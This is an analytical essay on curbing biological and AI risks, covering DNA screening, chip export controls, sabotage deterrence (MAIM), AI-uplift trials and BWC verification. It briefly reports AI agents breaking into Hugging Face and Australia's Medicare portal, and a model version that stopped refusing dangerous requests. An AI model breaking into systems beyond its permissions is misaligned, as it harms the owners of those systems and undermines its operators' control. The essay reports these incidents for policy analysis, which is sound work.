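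The trade in gene-length DNA is concentrated enough for a few governments to make a large difference. Of the roughly 200 companies that make it, 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. American buyers account for 30 to 40% of purchases, and foreign suppliers that want their business will have to follow the American rules. Mehta and Hopkins think the rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had already adopted better software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

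The EU is considering a law with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, and expects to adopt it in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled, and Britain has only voluntary guidance. China had no national policy when Mehta and Hopkins wrote, although its largest suppliers have promised to screen. American purchasing power cannot influence a Chinese company that sells only in China, so an approach meant to avoid relying on rivals still requires some cooperation from Beijing.

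Even committed supporters of screening expect it to become less useful. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, welcomed the American policy on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on DNA security, but wrote that new laboratory techniques mean screening gene-length orders alone is no longer enough. Sentinel Bio is extending its work to contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens, and says it would make screening a lower priority if technology overtook it.

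### Common rules for exporters

Governments have coordinated their controls on biological exports for decades without a treaty. In the 1980s Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran after buying ingredients from Western companies, and in 1985 Australia brought together fifteen countries to keep it from happening again. The resulting Australia Group now includes 42 countries and the European Union, according to *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group*, a statement by Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong.

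Members of the Australia Group agree on lists of chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment, and each requires its own exporters to obtain a licence for anything listed. The group's control list includes genes from listed organisms, even if a company has synthesised them (Australia Group, 2026). Each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence. But if one refuses a sale, the others have agreed to consult it before they approve essentially the same sale, which makes it harder for a buyer refused in one country to buy from another.

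*The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) calls the group's control lists a de facto international standard. The group publishes the lists, and its members encourage non-members to copy them. *Nuclear Disarmament and Non-Proliferation* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) mentions Japanese work with the Philippines on export controls. But China and Russia do not belong to the Australia Group, and BWC members have not settled a dispute over the controls, which some of them regard as discrimination against poorer countries.

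Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, extends the duty to have controls to every UN member. The WMD Commission wanted Washington to enforce this resolution more vigorously. Governments must make it a crime for private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must control related materials at home and at the border. The resolution has no control list of its own, so a government that starts from nothing often borrows the Australia Group's. A Security Council committee collects national reports and helps match countries that need assistance with those that offer it. The committee cannot punish a country that does little, and many countries still have incomplete laws on biological materials.

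### Export controls on AI chips

AI chips have no equivalent of Resolution 1540. The United States and a few allies control them, which is possible because so few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. In October 2022 the United States stopped selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands restricted equipment the following year.

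American rules rate a chip mainly by its total processing performance, which is how many trillion operations it performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For Nvidia's H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The rules of October 2023 set the main limit at 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese customers, with a score of about 2,400 but faster memory than the H100. Running a finished model depends heavily on memory speed, so the H20 was more useful than its score suggested.

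Policy has changed several times since. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, then allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to sales of the H200, whose score is about the same as the H100's, in return for 25%. A rule of January 2026 let officials approve such sales case by case, and limited China to half the volume sold to American customers. Washington restricted China's access again in November. Supporters of sales argue that a ban gives Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, a protected market. Opponents reply that China would use the chips to catch up.

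The controls have probably slowed Chinese companies without stopping them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on about 2,000 chips of a type that Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023, and many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was making millions of them.

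Better training methods limit how long a shortage of chips can hold anyone back. If the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, a developer with one part in k of the necessary computing has to wait

ln k ÷ ln 3 years

A developer with a tenth of the resources it needs for a particular ability must wait about two years to gain it. Export controls can therefore delay a rival while the leader moves further ahead, but they cannot permanently stop the rival from gaining that ability.

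### Smuggling and chip-location checks

Smuggling shortens the delay that export controls impose. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling goes unrecorded. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips, a small fraction of the central estimate for 2024.

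One remedy is a chip that can prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ 200 km × (delay in milliseconds ÷ 2)

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, who also sponsors one of the DNA bills, proposed requiring location checks on exported AI chips. Nvidia developed optional software for these checks later that year.

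Location checks would help officials find missing chips, but they don't show who is using the chips that stay where they are. A Chinese company can rent computing from a data centre in another country without moving any hardware. Checks may also discourage lawful buyers. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied existed. A government that fears American control of its data centres has another reason to buy from Huawei if chips can be tracked.

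### Punishing a biological attack

Supply controls make an attack harder to carry out. Deterrence is meant to make it unattractive, and threats of punishment work only if the attacker expects the victim to discover who was responsible. Let B be what a state gains from an attack, P the punishment, a the chance that the victim blames it if it is guilty, and f the chance that the victim blames it for an outbreak it did not cause. The state does better by holding back only if

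(a − f) × P > B

A state has less reason to behave if it expects to be blamed anyway. If investigators would blame it 60% of the time when it was guilty and 20% of the time when it was innocent, wrongdoing would raise its expected punishment by only 40% of the full penalty. Hasty accusations make it more likely that an innocent state is blamed, so they weaken deterrence even when they look tough.

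The American record of attributing biological attacks is not encouraging. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on its suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, an American government scientist who died before any trial. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense believes the science of attribution has improved since then but the country is still not fully ready to determine who is behind the next attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Eight years of DNA sales records should help investigators who suspect a synthetic agent, but not those tracing one grown from a natural sample.

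A country can also deter attacks by making them likely to fail. A government that can detect an outbreak early, treat the sick and produce a vaccine quickly gives an attacker less to gain, whoever the attacker is. Gronvall argues for spending more on vaccines and hospitals partly for this reason. The money also protects people from natural epidemics, so it is well spent even if nobody plans an attack.

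### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued for threatening dangerous AI projects before they succeed. Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason that a state which sees a rival close to superintelligence must fear that the rival will either control the system and be able to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it, in which case everyone may die. Either prospect would justify sabotage. Because each state knows that the others think so, none can expect to finish a race for dominance undisturbed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe that it already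 describes the great powers' situation. The possible responses range from spying and covert cyberattacks to open attacks on power supplies and, at the extreme, on data centres.

For the threat to keep the peace, several conditions have to hold.

1. Each state can learn of a rival's project early, and can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial work.
2. Both sides understand roughly what conduct would provoke sabotage.
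3. Sabotage would work, and the rival believes that it would.
4. The threatened state can notice the danger, decide and act before the project succeeds.
5. The victim would not answer sabotage with war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest agreeing in advance on the steps of escalation and building large data centres away from cities.
6. A state that shows restraint can expect others to leave it alone.

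Critics doubt most of these. Jason Ross Arnold's *"Superintelligence" Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on how hard it is to see what a rival has achieved, since an improvement in a training method, unlike a missile test, isn't visible from space. Peter Wildeford's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) adds that the line that would trigger sabotage is unclear, and that the effect of sabotage is uncertain while that of a nuclear weapon is well known. David Abecassis of MIRI accepts more of the idea but argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that it needs clearer limits, set well before superintelligence is within reach. Three analysts at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also questioned the nuclear comparison. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a state would strike first because of something that might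 happen.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that large AI projects employ too many people to keep their secrets from a determined intelligence service, and that a state need not be certain before it acts. They propose a clearer threshold, the point at which AI systems do AI research with little human help and so begin to improve their successors. They add that some vagueness about limits can deter, as it has in other conflicts. They think the alternatives, an unrestrained race or a ban that nobody can verify, are worse.

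If states sabotage on suspicion, as the reply about certainty allows, a careful developer may suffer nearly as much as a reckless one, so restraint brings little protection. False accusations weaken deterrence in biology for the same reason. The proposed line is also unclear, because companies hand over their research to AI one task at a time. MIRI's draft treaty also permits sabotage, but an accused state can at least see from the treaty's numerical limits what it should have done. MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what frightened governments might do than as a system they could safely rely on.

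### Keeping a lead

*Superintelligence Strategy* combines the threat of sabotage with controls on chips and investment in domestic AI and chip factories. The paper supports keeping the United States competitive but opposes a secret crash programme to build superintelligence, arguing that this would probably provoke China. Other advocates of a lead worry less about provocation and argue that the leading country can shape standards, equip its armed forces first, and has room to be careful. MIRI estimates the lead at six months. A longer lead would allow a longer pause, but this is a reason to seek one only if the leader is prepared to use some of it on safety.

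The Trump administration has refused to slow AI development. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, treats leadership in AI as a matter of prosperity and national security. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI is "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He argued that heavy regulation could kill a new industry just as it takes off, and suspected established companies of asking for rules that would protect them from competitors. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The administration expects American restraint to give China the advantage, because it does not trust the Chinese government to hold back too.

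Despite this, the administration has talked to Beijing. It can hold both positions because a channel for reporting incidents, or a shared way of testing models, would not require either country to train models more slowly.

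## Are states or small groups the main danger?

A treaty restrains governments directly but reaches a cult or a lone scientist only through national laws. Intelligence services and companies that check their customers can look for both kinds of threat. The choice between these measures therefore depends partly on whether states or small groups are more dangerous.

The yearly danger from any class of attacker is roughly a product of four numbers:

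number who could try × share who do try × chance of success × harm if they succeed

There are few states, but a state that tried would probably succeed and could do enormous harm. Small groups are far more numerous, but they rarely try and have usually failed. People disagree mostly about how often anyone will try and whether AI will make success more likely.

### What small groups have done so far

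In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee, a religious movement with a commune in Oregon, deliberately infected 751 people with salmonella. Forty-five went to hospital and nobody died. The plotters wanted to keep voters at home so their candidates would win a county election. Health investigators at first blamed poor hygiene among food workers. The truth came out a year later, when the commune's leadership split and its guru accused his former aides of the attack. Those aides had controlled the commune's medical clinic, so they had a trained nurse and a lawful reason to own laboratory supplies.

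Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had about 10,000 members in Japan, several trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to spread disease, but as far as anyone knows it made nobody ill. It also used chemical weapons, killing 13 people in a sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The biological work failed partly because the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara, preferred loyal followers to qualified ones and wanted quick results. Secrecy also kept his staff from asking outside experts what they were doing wrong.

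The anthrax letters of 2001 made 22 people ill, five of whom died. The FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, was a microbiologist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. A National Research Council panel concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one man with a government's training and materials carried out the attacks, and neither a treaty nor a list of terrorist suspects would have identified him.

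Disease killed just five people across the three cases. But only Aum was trying to kill on a large scale, so the cases include one real test of whether a group could do it.

### Who would want such a weapon?

According to Buchanan and colleagues, participants at the Livermore workshop in March 2026 thought that some large terrorist groups could probably develop biological weapons, now or eventually, but that almost none want them. Terrorists with political aims need a dramatic attack that people immediately connect with them. A disease takes time to appear and may look natural, so explosives suit them better. Apocalyptic groups are the exception, because some are willing to kill on a large scale without a political aim. The participants considered such groups too few and too small to develop biological weapons.

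They mostly doubted states' intent rather than their ability. They thought China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could almost certainly make biological weapons, but only North Korea seemed likely to intend to use them.

Aum fits this account badly, since it had plenty of money and people. Its failure is better evidence that secretive, authoritarian groups do science poorly than that they lack resources. The workshop summary is also inconsistent. One panel judged the technical difficulties too great for individuals and small groups, yet the key takeaways describe technical barriers as seemingly low and say there is "no good explanation" for how rarely anyone has used these weapons. Without one, nobody can be confident that their use will stay rare.

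People who expect new tools to let more actors cause harm start from skill instead of intent. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI companies, distinguishes two risks: AI may let less expert people use advanced biology, and it may increase the harm that anyone could do. The first risk mainly concerns small groups, while the second also concerns states and professional scientists.

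In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience was never much of an obstacle. They write for SecureBio, an American non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing a job and find hard to write down. They separate manual techniques, which a beginner can learn in weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years, and claim that the simplest route to harm needs only basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022 alone.

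At that rate, about 2.6 million people would graduate in twenty years. If one person in a million wanted to start an epidemic, that would include two or three of those graduates. If AI gave the same skills to 100 million people, it would include a hundred of them. The rarity of such intent is therefore less reassuring when more people have the skills, unless nearly everyone who tried would still fail.

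Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, thinks theory is a long way from practice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, which quotes him, says no textbook can teach the ability to work out why an experiment failed. Jia and colleagues are convincing about how quickly people learn basic techniques. It is much harder to establish how far those techniques would take an attacker, and nobody can responsibly demonstrate it.

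### A trial with 153 beginners

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an American organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Such questions don't measure whether the model would help a beginner do laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the companies' safety filters switched off. They attempted five tasks without instruction. Three of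 the tasks made up a core sequence that resembled producing a virus, though none of the work involved a dangerous virus.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

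Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The true effect could therefore be anything from lowering the chance of success by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

So few people finished the sequence that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect in 2025 but weak evidence against a moderate one. The work was also easier than a real project, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and nobody had to join the separate steps into one process. On the other hand, the models date from mid-2025, and later ones are more capable.

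### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

A later study, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), suggests that the age of the models mattered a good deal. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks, concentrating on a task in which people first had to choose materials and a method at a computer.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people in the AI group had begun the hands-on work with a choice that could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did succeed. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many of those had ordered several options and went on to use the wrong ones. The larger count put the success rate at about one in five, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

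If all 60 people who ordered materials had chosen well and then succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is generous, because the people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, developers can improve a model to correct its bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

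AI already seems to help beginners more when all the work happens on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. Hindustan Times reports that beginners with AI scored 28% on SecureBio's virology test, while leading experts without it averaged 22%. The latest models score between 55% and 61% on their own. Beginners evidently get much less out of a model than it can do, although part of the gap may be because they used older models.

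### What AI adds for trained scientists

Professionals can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, so trials with beginners may miss the people AI helps most. However, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two 2024 trials with experts that found little benefit. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild benefit that was not statistically significant. Anthropic's trial, with 30 experts, found no significant benefit.

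In September 2026, Anthropic said that models such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that its newer models could. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes the company's report, including a case from May in which a scientist asked Claude for help with a grant application. The proposed experiments could have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more dangerous, and Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body.

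That was one of five biological cases between late 2025 and mid-2026, some of which involved state-backed research groups, according to Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*. The users Anthropic described were trained people, some with government backing, unlike Aum's amateurs. If they are typical, AI may strengthen state programmes before it helps any cult.

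However, the cases are weak evidence of weapons work. Anthropic said it could not always tell such work from vaccine research, and outsiders cannot check its suspicions because it named nobody. Its filters may also flag a detailed scientific request more easily than a beginner's vague one.

Tests of AI models show high ability in biology but no recent leap. One OpenAI model, tested before release, outscored every expert who had taken SecureBio's virology test, SecureBio found. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's November flagship as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models. OpenAI has also begun testing skills that would matter mostly to professionals. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished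 results from seven academics.

### How long a control on a few developers lasts

Anthropic could ban the scientists it suspected because their questions passed through its systems, but it can't cut off someone who downloads an open-weight model. Open-weight models matter most to small groups, since a state may be able to train its own model or steal one. They could also let a secretive group ask for expert advice without revealing itself to anyone, which was difficult for Aum.

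Rules for the leading developers lose much of their effect once somebody publishes an equally capable model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. The two estimates used different methods, so the gap may not have shrunk by that much, and neither measured biology specifically.

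Suppose a company finishes a dangerous model in January and keeps it behind strict filters. If freely downloadable models lag three months behind, anyone could download an equally capable one in April, while a lag of a year would give governments until the following January to prepare. The new American rules on DNA orders take about eleven months from announcement to full effect, so even a government that acted on the day the model was finished would be ready in time only if the lag were a year.

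There is little evidence on biology. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes an informal test with one harmless question about preparing patients' samples. An expert scored the best answers from two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85%, and scored Claude Opus 5 at 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. One question cannot measure a gap between models, but the test illustrates a drawback of strict filters, which can turn away an honest researcher who then gets the answer elsewhere for five cents.

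Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, ran a trial before releasing its Beam model, comparing the plans that 20 participants produced with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives beginners material help towards a biological weapon. The result was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to support so firm a conclusion.

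Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 to show how much danger Beam would add to what people could already download. That comparison is sensible for one company, but if every company makes it, each new release may add only a little danger while the total keeps growing.

American rules for American companies would leave Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's models available. An agreement between states could therefore reduce the danger from small groups by limiting which models companies in each country may publish.

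### Accidents by people who mean well

Some of the worst incidents were accidents. In 1978 a photographer at a medical school in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory there. In 2004 researchers at an institute in Beijing caught SARS, and the infection spread outside and killed one person. In 2019 bacteria escaped from an animal vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, and infected more than 10,000 people with brucellosis, over ten times as many as the Rajneeshee attack and the anthrax letters together made ill.

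A ban on weapons does not cover such accidents, because the work has a peaceful purpose. Watching terrorists would not help either, because there is no plot to discover. The danger may also be growing. Buchanan and colleagues report that the number of laboratories built for the most dangerous pathogens is rising worldwide and that no international safety standards exist for them.

AI developers have accidents too, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal. A company can also accidentally weaken a safeguard. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested without OpenAI's external filters, rarely refused one kind of dangerous request that earlier models had usually refused under the same conditions. OpenAI supplied a corrected version after SecureBio reported this. Versions with all their safeguards had refused throughout, so the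 public would still have had some protection.

Safety standards, outside testing and prompt reporting do more about accidents than arms control or counterterrorism. Governments may also find them easier to discuss, because nobody has to accuse anyone of bad faith.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful study would be a larger laboratory trial with current models. If 6.6% of people succeed with only the internet, as in 2025, and AI doubles that rate, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That is roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A second trial should test trained biologists in the same way. If AI helps professionals much more than beginners, the case for watching state laboratories and vetting their staff becomes stronger. A large benefit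 for beginners would strengthen the case for supply controls and limits on open-weight models.

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, announced in November 2026, could pay for this. It will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Because the lab would be testing its donors' products, an outside body would need to control the design and publication of any trial. Researchers should also repeat the same biology tests on open and closed models every few months, to measure how the lag between them changes instead of guessing.

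Governments would need compulsory registers of escapes and near misses at both laboratories and AI developers. Without them, nobody can compare the yearly harm from accidents with the harm from attacks.

Intent is the hardest part to study, because no trial can measure it. Governments could publish more about plots that failed, and AI companies could let independent investigators examine the cases they block, including those that turned out to be harmless. But even good records would cover only the people someone had noticed. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, says nobody knows which kind of actor will try to exploit AI's biological abilities first.

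## Can compliance with a ban on biological weapons be checked?

When the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, Mahley argued that even the most intrusive inspections would not reliably show whether a country was complying with the BWC. Nobody has tested this claim by putting the protocol into practice, but there is evidence from a review by government experts, seven years of inspections in Iraq, and a short series of visits between Russia, Britain and the United States.

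Compliance is hard to check because, under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, the same tank of bacteria may be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. Measuring quantities helps less than it does with chemical weapons, because microbes multiply and a small stock can matter as much as a large one. Companies also have lawful trade secrets to protect. A drug maker may have spent years improving a bacterial strain, and a visitor who left with a sample would gain much of the benefit of that work.

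As a result, little is publicly known even about countries that others have suspected for decades. Drawing on published American assessments, the Livermore participants thought that Russia and North Korea probably have significant stockpiles and that Iran probably has none. They could not tell whether China has a stockpile. Buchanan and colleagues report that some participants questioned how serious the threat was because little public information corroborated it.

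Verification methods can be used to detect a weapons programme, detect the release of an agent, or identify who was behind a release, but few help with all three.

### What the experts concluded in 1993

In September 1991 the BWC's members asked a group of government experts to examine possible checks from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in Geneva under Tibor Tóth, who later chaired the protocol talks. Its report, VEREX (1993), gives the experts' first list of 21 measures, which they later modified.

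| Place | Type | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Off-site | Information monitoring | Publications; legislation; data on transfers and production; information shared between states |
| Off-site | Data exchange | Declarations; notifications |
| Off-site | Remote sensing | Satellites; aircraft; ground-based sensors |
| Off-site | Inspection from outside | Sampling; observation; auditing |
| On-site | Exchange visits | International arrangements |
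| On-site | Inspection | Interviews; visual inspection; identification of key equipment; auditing; sampling; medical examination |
| On-site | Continuous monitoring | Instruments; resident staff |

The experts assessed how well each measure could distinguish permitted from prohibited work, what it would cost, and how it would affect research and commercial secrets. They agreed that no single measure could show whether a state was breaking the treaty.

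The experts also examined five combinations of measures. Measures can strengthen each other, as when an auditor finds purchases that a declaration does not explain. The experts most often named declarations as useful to combine with other measures. But they warned that some weaknesses remain in any combination and that combining measures can make the limitations worse. Many measures would also need an agreed list of agents and quantities, which the experts found difficult to draw up.

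VEREX concluded by consensus that some measures would help to strengthen the BWC. The United States took part, and a senior arms-control official led its delegation, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1993). This conclusion is more hopeful than Mahley's, but the experts addressed the easier question of whether the measures could provide useful information. They did not estimate how often inspectors would detect cheating.

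The group also heard about two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine facility and one by Britain at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. The countries reported that inspectors had not compromised commercial secrets. That is some evidence against one of Mahley's objections, although it comes from governments judging their own trials. As far as anyone knows, neither plant had anything illegal to find, so the trials could not show whether inspectors would detect a violation.

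### Iraq's growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its biological weapons, and set up a new body, UNSCOM, to inspect. Iraq first said it had no such weapons. When inspectors arrived that August, it admitted only to a small defensive research project. The inspectors also visited Al Hakam, a desert plant that Iraq said made animal feed. It was Iraq's main factory for biological weapons, and it stayed open for almost five more years.

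Records exposed the false account. UNSCOM learned from suppliers and foreign governments that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, mostly in 1988. Iraq said its hospitals needed the medium for diagnosing patients. UNSCOM estimated that they used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the imports would have lasted

39,000 kg ÷ 200 kg a year = 195 years

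Growth medium spoils within several years. Iraq's supply had also arrived in large drums, whereas hospitals normally buy small packs. Inspectors could find only about 22 tonnes. Iraq claimed that it had sent the other 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed them there after the war.

On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin for weapons, but denied having filled any weapons with them. On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. His defection led Iraq to admit that it had filled bombs and missile warheads too. Import records had led to the first admission before Kamel defected, although people often credit him with the whole discovery.

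UNSCOM found Iraq's biological weapons programme and supervised the demolition of its Al Hakam plant in 1996, but it could never confirm Iraq's claim that it had secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records. That question was still open when inspectors left in December 1998, and American analysts treated such gaps in the evidence as signs of hidden weapons in their mistaken 2002 estimate.

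Iraq is the best evidence that inspectors can expose a biological programme, but they had advantages there that no treaty is likely to give them. Iraq had lost a war, the Security Council kept sanctions in place until it cooperated, and inspectors could go anywhere at short notice for as long as they liked. They still took four years to get the first admission. Their accounting also depended on foreign sales records, which would reveal much less about a country with a large biotechnology industry of its own.

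### The visits to Russia, Britain and the United States

The Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in history when Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991, and a Soviet team toured American sites that December. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had continued in breach of the BWC. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open non-military sites to one another's inspectors and to work out rules for visiting military ones.

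GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, hoped in 1993 that the arrangement might show how to overcome the obstacles to verification. Western teams visited Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams then visited Britain and the United States. The three governments never agreed on rules for military sites. Russia wanted equal access to Western facilities, including some in other countries, and would not open its main military laboratories on terms the other two accepted. The visits stopped in 1994, and the talks faded out over the next two years. Russia's main military laboratories have stayed closed to outside inspectors.

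Several of the Western experts came back from the 1991 trip convinced that Soviet explanations for particular buildings and equipment were false. Their hosts denied it, and no neutral body could settle the dispute. A Soviet team also toured American sites. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official of the Soviet programme who was on that team, later wrote that he had seen no weapons work there, but that Moscow wanted a report saying the opposite.

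These visits are evidence that governments can defeat an inspection that has no referee and no agreed way to reach the most suspicious sites. They are weaker evidence that biological work is inherently too hard to inspect, though they are sometimes cited as proof of that. An international inspectorate would have supplied the referee, but it is harder to see how it would have got into a Russian military laboratory.

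### Why most alarms would be false

Few countries will ever start under as much suspicion as Iraq did in 1991. A routine verification system would have to find a few dishonest laboratories among a very large number of honest ones, which is the same problem intelligence analysts face when they search for warning signs.

Take the same invented country, where 5 of 10,000 laboratories do illicit work. Suppose a routine screen catches 90% of those 5 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags

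- 0.90 × 5 = 4.5 illicit laboratories, and
- 0.05 × 9,995 = about 500 innocent ones.

Although the screen sounds accurate, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. The table shows what happens when inspectors recheck the flagged laboratories using other methods that are equally accurate and whose errors are unrelated.

| Checks that a laboratory has failed | Illicit | Innocent | Chance that it is illicit |
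|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.5 | 500 | 0.9% |
| Two | 4.05 | 25 | 14% |
| Three | 3.6 | 1.2 | 74% |

After three checks, the list is short and most of the laboratories on it are illicit, but the checks have wrongly cleared more than a quarter of the illicit ones. That may be acceptable if all five illicit laboratories belong to one government, since finding any of them would expose the programme.

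In biology, it is hard to find two checks whose errors are independent. A vaccine plant that works with a dangerous microbe will look suspicious in trade records, in satellite pictures and to a visitor, all for the same innocent reason. If half of the 500 false alarms come from laboratories like this, and the second check flags all of them again, about 262 innocent laboratories remain flagged instead of 25. The chance that a flagged laboratory is illicit is then about 1.5%, hardly better than before. A useful second check has to test something different, such as whether the plant sells as much vaccine as its purchases imply. UNSCOM made a similar comparison for Iraq's hospitals.

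The result also depends on prior suspicion. If other evidence already makes a site 50% likely to be illicit, one failed check of the same quality raises that to 95%. This is the strongest reason to prefer challenge investigations to random visits, and it means a biological inspectorate would depend heavily on good intelligence.

### Investigating an alleged attack

The UN Secretary-General may investigate reports that someone has used biological or chemical weapons. The General Assembly gave him this power in 1987, and the Security Council endorsed it the following year. Any UN member can request an inquiry, and he can begin one without the Council's permission, so no permanent member can veto it. He has no standing inspectors, so he assembles each team from lists of experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance.

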